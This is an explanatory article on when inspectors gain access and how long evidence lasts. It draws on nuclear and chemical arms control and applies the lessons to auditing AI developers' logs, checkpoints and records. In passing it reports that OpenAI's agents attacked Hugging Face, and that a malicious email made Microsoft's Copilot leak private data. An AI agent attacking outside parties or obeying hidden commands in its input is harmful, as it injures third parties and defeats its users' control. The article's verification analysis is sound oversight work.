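# When inspectors get access: inspection timing and after-the-fact verification, from arms control to AI audits

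## What inspection timing is and why it matters

Inspection timing is when inspectors get access to the places, people and records that could show what somebody did. Negotiators of nuclear, chemical and missile treaties have argued over it for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem when they let outsiders examine their systems.

In early 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, made surprise visits to trading companies in Baghdad and copied their hard drives. The records showed that aluminium tubes suspected of being for uranium centrifuges were for rockets. Ten years earlier, in South Africa, the agency had arrived after the government had dismantled its nuclear weapons and destroyed most of the paperwork. Inspectors later reached sites in Syria and Iran after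 the governments had cleared away the buildings.

In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) describes the inspections in Iraq and South Africa, both of which he took part in as an inspector. South Africa cooperated fully, and he reports that its declarations about the weapons proved true as far as anyone could determine. But the weapons were gone, so the inspectors had to reason from circumstantial, second-hand data. His first lesson for future missions is that nobody should destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analyzed.

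### The basic terms

Verification means checking whether a party kept a rule or told the truth, using evidence that the party does not fully control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it more simply as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes processes or tools that give one party greater confidence in another's compliance. A late visit usually provides less of that confidence.

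The clause about control matters. If the operator of a nuclear plant takes material out of a container and leaves the accounts unchanged, the books still balance but no longer match what is in the container. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), an inspector can detect this only by measuring the container's contents and comparing the result with the declared figure. After-the-fact verification applies the same test to past conduct, using whatever traces and records remain.

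A *routine inspection* takes place under standing terms and needs no suspicion. IAEA inspectors use these visits to check that a plant's reports match its records and that nuclear material is where the state says it is. An *inspection on request* takes place because someone has raised a question. It is called a special inspection in nuclear safeguards and a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. The IAEA may seek a special inspection when it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. Under the standard agreement, it must consult the state first, and it needs the state's consent to go beyond the places open to routine inspection.

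*Continuous presence* removes the gap between visits. In what the IAEA calls continuous inspection, its staff witness key operations and record operating data to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happened to the nuclear material. Inspectors can do much of this with seals, cameras and instruments, so they do not always need to be in the building.

The *notice period* runs from when inspectors tell a party they are coming until they enter. For routine nuclear inspections, the standard minimum is 24 hours at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. The *interim* is usually longer. It begins with the first sign that questions may come, such as a press report or a complaint from a former employee, and also ends at entry. A party that expects questions can use the whole interim to prepare, so a two-hour notice period gives little protection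 if the interim has already lasted a year.

*Managed access* is entry under limits that protect secrets, such as covers over equipment or an agreed route through a building. States that have signed the additional protocol, a voluntary supplement to the standard nuclear agreement, may request managed access to protect commercial information or knowledge useful for making weapons. The limits must still allow inspectors to provide "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material".

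### From the act to the finding

Five points are enough to describe most inspections. Apart from the 1977 alarm, the dates in the table come from Kelley's account of South Africa. South Africa built its weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building them did not violate the treaty.

| Point | What happens | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A party does the thing in question | Runs a weapons programme from 1970, builds seven nuclear explosive devices, and secretly dismantles them by 1991 |
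| First suspicion | Somebody outside has a reason to ask | 1977: foreign governments learn of a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. In 1991 the country's first full report to the IAEA adds to the suspicion by listing a large, previously undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium |
| Request | Inspectors ask to come, or the party invites them | 1993: the government announces the former programme and invites the IAEA |
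| Entry | Inspectors reach the place, the people or the files | 1993 |
| Finding | Inspectors reach a conclusion that others can act on | Main outline clear within six months; first report verified by 1995; formal conclusion on all nuclear material in 2010 |

Until outsiders suspect a violation, they aren't looking for evidence of it, and some of that evidence disappears even if nobody destroys it deliberately. Radioactive traces fade, computers overwrite old logs, and employees leave or forget.

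An inspected party may learn that it is under suspicion well before anyone requests an inspection, and can start moving evidence. South Africa's best evidence disappeared in this gap, when the government took the devices apart years after the first alarm. It owed inspectors no access to its weapons sites at the time, so no rule about notice could have preserved the evidence. Inspectors sometimes lengthen the gap themselves, because demanding a special inspection can set off a crisis with a sovereign state. Kelley counts only two uses of the power in about fifty years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.

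Once inspectors request access, the inspected party knows roughly what they want to see, and it can coach staff and rewrite records before they arrive. Nuclear plants can also lend each other material for the day, so that inspectors count the same material twice, which inspectors call borrowing. To counter this, the IAEA inspects both plants at the same time or within a short time of each other.

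Inspectors still need time to reach a finding after they gain entry, and a decision may come first. The threat of war stopped the Baghdad searches in early March 2003. By then, Kelley writes, the United States was plainly determined to invade, and after the invasion an American survey confirmed virtually everything the nuclear inspectors had found. Inspectors can also lose evidence during this time. In the late 1990s the IAEA mislaid its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them.

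### Whether, when, and how predictably

People often conflate whether inspectors have a right to enter, when they can use it, and how well the other side can predict the visit. An agreement can be generous on one of these and useless on another.

Iran is a current example of inspectors having a right they cannot use. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, Iran has accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. On 12 June 2025 it declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. That day Israel, later joined by the United States, began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). As a result,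 the IAEA cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not mean the agency has found that Iran diverted any material.

South Africa was not obliged to give the IAEA access to its former weapons sites, but it gave the agency a standing invitation to all of them. In Iraq after 1991, the United Nations Security Council imposed about the widest inspection right on record, covering any place at any time. Even so, Kelley found that inspectors and Iraqi officials almost always had to agree on times and places to get the job done. The surprise searches in Baghdad were a rare exception.

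In the IAEA's usage, a short-notice inspection comes with less warning than the standard agreement provides, an unannounced inspection comes with none, and a random inspection falls on a date chosen by chance. The amount of notice and the way the date is chosen are separate properties. An operator who gets a week's notice of a random inspection can't plan for it months ahead, but still has a week to tidy up. Operators can also predict an unannounced inspection if it takes place on the first Monday of March every year. For this reason, the IAEA combines short notice with random dates at some plants. Anyone drafting access terms should check that they specify how dates are chosen, since a word such as "unannounced" covers only notice.

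### The same questions inside an AI company

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. A *training run* is the process that sets those numbers, and for the largest models it uses thousands of specialised chips for months. Developers save copies of the model during the run, called *checkpoints*. A *log* is a computer's record of events as they happen. A *transcript* is a fuller record of one session: what the model received, what it wrote, and any commands it issued to other software.

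*Release* makes a model available to customers or the public. Before release, the company's own staff often use the model during a period of *internal deployment*, sometimes for serious work that no outsider sees. An *outside evaluator* is someone not on the developer's staff who tests a model or examines its behavior. The non-profit METR did this after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Some evaluators get a *testing window*, a number of days with a model before its release. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company with continuing access, the closest equivalent in AI to continuous presence.

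The same five points apply to AI audits. The act may be a training run that broke a stated limit, an internal deployment that skipped a promised test, or something the model itself did while connected to the internet. Suspicion may start with an employee or the victim of an intrusion. Entry may mean an account on the company's systems rather than a physical visit. If the company releases the model before the evaluator reports, the finding comes too late to affect the release decision, though it may affect the next one.

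### How far the comparison goes

Arms control and AI audits are most alike in their need for secrecy. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a scheme for checking reductions in weapons material, and engineers tested "information barriers", which let a machine reach a decision without showing classified data to the inspector. AI developers similarly guard their models, data and code, and Baker and colleagues consider only methods that could keep them confidential.

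In both arms control and AI audits, the party being inspected has an interest in the result. Iraq opened its commercial records in 2003 because it expected them to clear it, and they did. South Africa declared its foreign suppliers and military delivery systems off limits beforehand, and Kelley judges that neither limit prevented a conclusion. A company that hires an evaluator is closer to South Africa in 1993 than to Iraq in 1991, since it can negotiate the limits and can in principle refuse access. Whether its limits are as harmless as South Africa's depends on what they exclude, and the evaluator may be unable to tell.

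Inspectors in both fields also have to establish what they are inspecting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from the outside, though the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them. An evaluator who queries a model faces a similar difficulty, because the answers don't prove that the company uses the same model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart list this among the main obstacles to testing another party's models.

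The comparison between arms control and AI audits is weakest on physical traces. Handling uranium leaves particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across on walls and equipment, even if nobody wants a record. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computation from forbidden. That is true if they simply walk through the building, but less true if the data centre has been equipped in advance. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this: chips that log their own activity, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these. Most evidence about AI therefore exists because someone arranged to keep it, so the most important decisions about timing come before the computation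 that inspectors want to check.

An inspector can take away an exact copy of a model checkpoint and study it years later, which no one can do with a centrifuge hall. But a developer can delete the original and every copy in minutes, leaving no physical remains to sample. Developers also revise their models often, so an evaluator who waits a month for access may find a different system from the one that prompted the request, unless someone saved the old version.

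Inspecting a company also differs from inspecting a state. A company is not sovereign, so its government can pass a law that compels it to open its files, which the IAEA cannot do to a state. A company also has fewer means of hiding things than a state with an intelligence service. But most evaluators have no treaty or long-established inspectorate behind them. Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about governments checking each other, though they expect many of their methods to work for domestic regulation of companies as well.

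Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections to the comparison were that software is intangible, AI moves fast, private firms lead it, and monitoring is hard. She replies that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings without being a template, and that learning why a nuclear method would fail for AI is itself useful. An earlier study she covers, by Mauricio Baker, argues more hopefully that certain preparations would shrink the problems of checking AI agreements to a size that nuclear arms control has handled before. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes that argument but observes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is advancing too quickly to give inspectors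 that long to prepare.

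## Estimating how long the evidence will last

To set a sensible deadline for access, planners have to list the traces a violation would leave and estimate how long each would stay detectable, which is its *evidence lifetime*. That lifetime has to cover the whole delay between the violation and the first measurement, including any weeks before anyone suspected it. Physicists can calculate how fast some traces decay, but others last until the inspected party removes them, so their lifetimes have to be estimated differently.

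### Deadlines built around decay

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Monitoring stations around the world record ground tremors, sound waves and airborne radioactivity, and a member state that finds something suspicious in the data can ask for an on-site inspection. The treaty and its Protocol, in the edition published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation that would carry out the inspection, set these deadlines:

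| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The suspected state learns of the request | 6 hours after the request |
| The suspected state offers an explanation | 72 hours after being asked for one |
| The treaty's Executive Council decides; approval takes at least 30 votes | 96 hours after the request |
| Inspectors arrive at the point of entry | 6 days after the request |
| Inspectors begin work in the area | 72 hours after arrival |
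| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| The inspection ends | 60 days after approval, or up to 130 if the Council grants an extension |

On the slowest schedule these rules allow, inspectors start work nine days after the request and finish 134 days after it. CTBTO explains that they start quickly mainly to detect aftershocks, which become rarer every day, and radioactive elements with short half-lives. But the deadlines run from the request, and this evidence starts to fade at the explosion. If a state spends two weeks studying seismic records before it files, inspectors arrive two weeks later and have less evidence to find.

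Nobody has yet used these rules to inspect a state suspected of a nuclear test, so the timetable, though carefully designed, has never been tried on an uncooperative host. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine are missing, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) counts 179 ratifications in total. Inspectors are meanwhile practising in field exercises. The one described in Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) is only the third large one in the organisation's history, after Kazakhstan in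 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

### How much is left when inspectors arrive

An underground nuclear explosion produces radioactive forms of xenon and argon. These gases barely react with rock, so some can seep up into the soil, where inspectors collect samples through tubes driven several metres into the ground.

A half-life is the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays. If t is the number of days since the explosion, then:

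remaining share = 2^(−t / half-life)

Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.2 days, so after 6 days about 45% of the original amount remains (2^(−6/5.2) ≈ 0.45). Argon-37 lasts much longer, with a half-life of 35 days.

| Days since the explosion | What could be happening | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Inspectors arrive, after a request on the day of the explosion | 45% | 89% |
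| 9 | They begin work at the latest permitted time | 30% | 84% |
| 23 | They begin work, after a request that came two weeks late | 5% | 63% |
| 60 | An inspection without an extension is nearly over | 0.03% | 30% |
| 134 | The longest possible inspection ends | Practically none | 7% |

*Xenon-133 and argon-37 left in the ground, by the formula above. The third row adds 14 days of hesitation to the second.*

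If inspectors arrive two weeks later, five-sixths of the xenon they could have found will have decayed, but only a quarter of the argon-37. The choice of trace therefore matters as much as how quickly they arrive. *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection* (2011) recommends argon-37 partly because its half-life leaves enough time to complete an inspection before decay limits the measurement.

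Someone drafting a deadline needs to solve the formula for the delay. If inspectors can work with a given share of the original amount, the longest tolerable delay is the half-life multiplied by log₂(1/share). If 1% is enough, the delay can be about 35 days for xenon-133 and 233 days for argon-37. A detector ten times as sensitive adds 3.3 half-lives, or 17 days for xenon and 116 for argon. The 1% is only an illustration, since the real limit depends on the size of the explosion, how much gas reached the soil, and the equipment. In CTBTO's magazine in 2010, the geophysicist Charles Carrigan put the detection limit for these gases below about one part in 10²⁰.

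Inspectors can also come too early. In an experiment at the Nevada Test Site, researchers placed bottles of two tracer gases in a cavity about 400 yards underground and set off a chemical explosion to simulate a one-kiloton nuclear test. The Los Angeles Times article *Nosing Out Illegal Nuclear Tests Is Possible, Study Says* reports that monitors near the surface first detected sulphur hexafluoride after 50 days, and helium 325 days after that. If xenon-133 and argon-37 took 50 days to surface, only 0.13% of the xenon would be left, compared with 37% of the argon. A gas with a short half-life is useful only if it escapes quickly, through a leak or a wide crack, and a single early visit could miss a gas that rises slowly. The treaty's long second phase reduces that risk to some extent.

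### Finding the place and proving the act

Carrigan points out that most of what inspectors would find wouldn't prove a nuclear test, because it could have an innocent explanation. Mines also have explosions, tunnels and cables, and surface radiation may come from legitimate nuclear work or from tests that predate the treaty. These signs can help inspectors search the permitted 1,000 square kilometres for a target that may lie beneath only a few hundred square metres. But he argues that inspectors need to find significant levels of the short-lived gases in the soil above the target to show that a nuclear explosion happened there recently.

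These gases are good evidence partly because they disappear within days or weeks, so their presence rules out an old test. Argon-39, by contrast, has a half-life of 269 years. *Measurements of Argon-39 from locations near historic underground nuclear explosions* (2021) reports highly elevated levels in soil gas at three Nevada sites, decades after the tests. An inspector who arrives a year late could still find argon-39, but would struggle to show that it came from a new explosion if the site had been used for earlier tests.

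A trace can also become ambiguous before it disappears. Civilian reactors release xenon, as nuclear explosions do, and one way to tell the two sources apart is to compare several xenon isotopes, including xenon-135. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about nine hours, so the comparison works only for a release caught in the first few days, before treaty inspectors could arrive. *Argon-37 Field Instrument for On-Site Inspection* (2025) proposes also measuring argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the surrounding soil, to help distinguish the sources.

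Aftershocks fade in a different pattern, which seismologists usually describe with the Omori law. The number per day falls roughly in proportion to 1/t^p, where t is the time since the event and p is often near 1. If p is exactly 1, day 10 has a tenth as many aftershocks as day 1, and day 60 has a sixtieth. The number drops fastest in the first days, but a few aftershocks continue long afterwards. The poster *Spatio-temporal variations of short-period S wave attenuation field* gives 25 months as the usual upper limit for underground nuclear tests.

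North Korea's test site has not followed this pattern. Adushkin, Kitov and Sanina (2025), in *Aftershock emission at the DPRK Punggye-ri test site is continuing*, found that tremors had continued for more than seven years after the 2017 explosion and had become more frequent since late 2023. So the average lifetime of a trace is a poor guide to any single site. It is safer for inspectors to plan around the short end of the range, because a trace that lasts longer than estimated does them no harm.

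The treaty also controls when inspectors may use each technique. For the first 25 days after approval, they may take photographs, measure radiation, collect samples and record aftershocks. They may use ground-penetrating radar or active seismic surveys to look for cavities and rubble only after that, and drilling needs a separate vote. The stated reason for this order is to start with the least intrusive methods, but it also suits the evidence, because a cavity deep underground will still be there in the second month.

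### Chemical attacks in Syria

A chemical weapons agent may disappear quickly while its breakdown products remain. The nerve agent sarin reacts with water, but one of the compounds it forms has almost no other source, so finding that compound is nearly as good as evidence as finding sarin.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. A United Nations team was already in the city to examine earlier allegations. It reached the first site on 26 August, five days after the attack, and the others on 28 and 29 August. Its September report described sarin and its breakdown products in samples from the area, and signs of exposure in survivors' blood and urine. The chemical evidence had lasted well, but the sites were already compromised. Many people had walked through them, and people arrived carrying other suspected munitions while the team was working. The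 inspectors warned that people were moving potential evidence and might be manipulating it.

The attack in Douma took place on 7 April 2018. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reached Damascus a week later, but security problems kept them out of Douma until 21 April, 14 days after the attack. In their final report of March 2019, they said they had found various chlorinated compounds but no nerve agents or nerve-agent breakdown products. They concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

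Chlorine gas disperses rapidly, and several of the compounds it leaves can have ordinary sources, so the OPCW had to rely more on gas cylinders, damage to buildings and witnesses. Two former inspectors later disputed its conclusion, but the OPCW stood by it. The chemical probably explains more of this difference in evidence than the extra nine days do, because sarin leaves a distinctive residue, unlike chlorine. An inspection regime that must cover both therefore has to be fast enough for chlorine.

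### When someone removes the evidence

Deliberate removal has no fixed rate, so the estimate depends on what the inspected party has to move, how many people and machines it has, and when it starts. Staff can shred or burn a room full of documents in hours and truck away equipment in days. Buildings take longer. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria on 6 September 2007, and satellite images show that Syria had cleared away the remains by 24 October, about seven weeks later. Razing a large site and carting off its soil can take months, as it may have at Lavizan-Shian in Iran between August 2003 and the spring of 2004.

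Under the test-ban timetable, the suspected state hears of the request within six hours, and inspectors might not start work for nine days. That is enough time to remove documents and portable equipment, but hardly enough to hide a collapsed cavity hundreds of metres down. If the case depends on documents, someone needs to secure copies before the dispute begins.

Some physical traces are very hard to remove. The IAEA found uranium particles in Syria and Iran after the buildings were gone. Another lasting trace is in the cores of reactors that use graphite blocks to slow down neutrons. The graphite contains tiny amounts of boron and other impurities. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons far more readily than boron-11, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as the reactor runs. Analysts measure this ratio in small samples from several parts of the core and work out how many neutrons passed through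 the graphite. With a model of the reactor, they can then estimate how much plutonium it has made and compare that with what the state declared. After long exposures, most of the boron-10 is gone, but analysts can use other impurities, such as titanium.

The operator cannot reverse this change, and replacing the graphite would mean rebuilding the core, so the record lasts as long as the graphite does. The method gives the total plutonium produced over the reactor's whole life. An inspector can't use it to determine which year's operation produced the plutonium, even though people sometimes call it dating. It would expose a false declared total, but would be little help in deciding whether a state broke a ban that began partway through the reactor's life.

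### How long AI evidence lasts

Most records inside an AI company remain complete until a person or an automatic schedule deletes them, so they neither decay gradually like xenon nor persist like graphite. A log with a 30-day limit is complete on day 30 and may be gone on day 31, so an investigator who is slightly late can lose all of it. Unlike radioactive decay, however, deletion can be suspended with a single instruction.

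In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what investigators need after an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser) causes harm. The list starts with complete logs of inputs and outputs for both the model and the software around it. It also includes the model's written reasoning, though they caution that this doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. To replay the event, investigators also need the same model version, settings and software environment. A saved model without the surrounding software may therefore act differently from the one that caused the incident.

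Ezell and colleagues also report how long companies kept such logs in 2025. Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the company stores nothing unless the law requires it. The longer period applies only if a violation is detected, so if nobody notices one for six weeks, the 30-day limit has already passed. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that a company can extend when questions arise, and longer storage from the start for agents in riskier work, such as those with access to payment accounts.

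A court can impose a similar extension. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to save new logs until late September. Such an order can't recover logs deleted before it was issued, and keeping a file doesn't show that nobody has edited it. Showing that requires something like a hash commitment, a digital fingerprint of the file held by an outside party.

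Outsiders also hold evidence, but it often doesn't explain why an incident happened. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. They could describe the email and the leak, but Ezell and colleagues note that without internal logs, outsiders could not tell whether the assistant had misclassified the hidden commands as the user's own or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

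The table applies the same questions to six kinds of AI evidence. The speeds are rough estimates for a developer that controls its own storage, and some records may last longer in forgotten backups.

| Evidence | Who can erase it | How fast | Practice or law, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary machine state, such as working memory or the contents of an agent's shopping cart | Whoever ends the session; much of it also vanishes unaided | Seconds to hours | Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the state of tools before, during and after use |
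| Action logs and transcripts | The developer, or the business running the agent | Minutes by command, or automatically on a set date | Anthropic in 2025: 30 days by default, up to two years for detected violations. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems, from the date those rules apply |
| Checkpoints | The developer | Minutes | In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the final weights (the numbers that make up a model) of publicly released models for at least the company's lifetime. The promise does not extend to every checkpoint saved during training |
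| Training data | The developer; outside suppliers can also withdraw their copies | Hours to days for a large collection | The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and data, which is less than keeping a full copy |
| Staff memory | Nobody directly, though a company can coach staff or discourage them from talking | Detail fades over weeks and months | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks |
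| Outputs held by outsiders | Each customer, victim or website owner | Varies by holder; the developer usually cannot reach these copies | No common period. An OpenAI user who reports a problem can supply a conversation number, which lets the company find the matching log if it still has it |

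## Setting routine visits and notice periods

Inspectors who come only when somebody is suspicious usually come late, so most inspection systems also include routine visits. The rules for these visits have to set how often inspectors come and how much warning they give. The IAEA has explicit rules for both. It sets the frequency mainly by how quickly a state could turn diverted material (material secretly taken out of peaceful use) into a weapon, rather than by how long the evidence lasts.

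### How often the IAEA visits

The calculation starts with the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

The agency then estimates the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. It assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, practised the process and tested the rest of the bomb. It doesn't count the time to move the material or assemble the weapon. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA uses these estimates to set *timeliness goals*, the target times for detecting that a significant quantity is missing.

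| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, fresh fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in fuel that has been in a reactor | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Each goal equals or exceeds the longest time in its range. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next visit. Monthly visits alone are too infrequent for the most dangerous material, so inspectors also need seals, cameras or a continuous presence.

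The agency can accept longer intervals between visits in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. It reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency now plans inspections separately for each state, based on the plausible routes to a weapon there, so two similar plants in different countries may get different numbers of visits.

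States also negotiated a ceiling. The model for the standard agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, allows at most one routine inspection a year where a facility has only a few kilograms of plutonium or the equivalent. A reactor can receive up to 50 person-days of inspection a year. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit is:

maximum person-days per year = 30 × √E, or 450 if that is higher

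E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium these are ordinary kilograms. A plant with 900 kg of plutonium could therefore receive up to 900 person-days of inspection a year, enough for two or three inspectors every day. Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium can get only twice as much inspection. With this ceiling, an operator knows the maximum routine inspection it could face, but inspectors who become uneasy about a plant cannot keep adding routine visits.

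### How much warning operators get

The standard minimum notice to an operator is 24 hours or a week, depending on the material. The notice must name the inspectors, the facilities and the dates. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) cites this rule to argue that the inspections are hardly surprising.

That criticism of the ordinary rule is fair, but the same agreement lets the IAEA make some routine visits without notice, chosen by random sampling. Inspectors must still take the operator's work programme into account. Where practicable, they tell the state roughly when to expect visits, including unannounced ones.

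Travel arrangements can give a visit away too. A state approves each inspector by name and may require a visa, and an inspector who needs a new visa for every trip can't arrive without warning. The additional protocol later addressed this by requiring multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Inspectors may also have to wait at the gate. Under Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021 (SaO)* (2021), an operator has up to two hours to let them in for an unannounced inspection.

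At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA makes surprise visits more effective by having the operator declare its figures first. The operator regularly sends data to a secure electronic mailbox on what material has arrived, is being processed and has left. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the declarations with the material. The operator doesn't know which declarations they will check when it submits them, so any false one could be exposed.

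### Why the additional protocol has a two-hour rule

Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked declared material at agreed points in declared plants. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, which more frequent visits to the same points would probably not have revealed. In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). It could introduce some of the resulting measures under existing agreements, but others needed new legal powers. According to the US government's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, this work led to the model additional protocol in 1997, with broader declarations by states and access to more places.

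Under the protocol, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, including its reasons and planned activities. If inspectors are already on a site for a routine inspection or to check a plant's design, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

Two hours is little time to empty a building while inspectors are on the site. But the operator may have had a week's warning of the original visit, and a careful operator would have used it to clear the other buildings too. The two-hour rule therefore works best when the original visit was also a surprise. The agency also can't make such requests routinely, because the protocol forbids it to check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

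States can also decline the protocol. Nuclear Engineering International reports that at the end of 2024, 31 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force but no additional protocol. For those states, the IAEA could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use.

### Naming the site at the last moment

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each country carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. The inspecting country had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed, but it named the site only after the team had arrived.

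Within an hour of learning which site the inspectors had chosen, the host had to stop moving missiles, launchers and other items subject to inspection out of it. The host could then take up to a day to bring the inspectors there. It had at least 32 hours' warning that inspectors would visit some site, but only an hour to move anything away from the chosen one. To be safe, it would have had to prepare every eligible site, at great expense and in view of the other side's satellites.

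At a missile base, the inspectors also chose what to examine only after the host had told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried. They picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could keep covered. As with the fuel plants' mailbox, giving a false figure was risky because the host didn't know which figures the inspectors would check.

The two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Its timetable is still a useful model for other agreements.

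### Staying at the gate

Inspectors who are stationed at a site continuously don't have to give notice. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, let each country station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still making the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside.

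For 13 years, American inspectors monitored the exits of the Votkinsk missile plant day and night and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Because they were always there, no one could time a shipment to fall between visits. But they would have missed a missile built elsewhere, and they needed agreed procedures for looking inside containers. In March 1990, during a dispute over an American X-ray scanner, Soviet officials shipped several missiles from the plant without scans, despite the inspectors' protests.

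*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for the chips that train large AI models. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access, because Scher and colleagues think reliable checks on how the chips are used will probably require it. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips, which would reduce the number of inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such verification could leak sensitive information.

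### Calculating the chance of catching a violation

Most inspectors can't stay on site permanently, so they need to estimate what a few visits would achieve. The IAEA bases this estimate on how often inspectors inspect and how long evidence of a violation lasts. A simple model combines these two factors.

Divide the year into n equal periods and choose m of them at random for visits. Suppose that a violation leaves evidence for L periods, and that any visit during that time finds it. Inspectors miss the violation only if all their visits fall in the other n − L periods, so:

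chance of catching it = 1 − C(n−L, m) / C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods from n. With 12 months and 3 visits, there are C(12, 3) = 220 possible schedules. If the evidence lasts one month, 165 of those schedules miss it, so the chance of catching the violation is 25%. If it lasts three months, only 84 miss it, and the chance rises to 62%.

| Evidence lasts | 1 visit a year | 3 visits a year | 6 visits a year |
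|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 months | 25% | 62% | 91% |
| 6 months | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

*Chance that at least one randomly timed visit catches a violation, by the formula above.*

The model leaves out end effects. Evidence of a violation in December would last into the next year, when inspectors would make a new set of visits. The model's figure is also too high if inspectors sometimes overlook evidence.

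The formula gives the same answer if you swap m and L, so three visits with evidence that lasts one month are as effective as one visit with evidence that lasts three months. Keeping records longer can therefore substitute for more visits. Suppose an AI company deletes its logs after 30 days and auditors check them on three random dates a year. If the company kept the logs for 90 days instead, the chance of catching a violation recorded in them would rise from 25% to 62% with the same number of visits.

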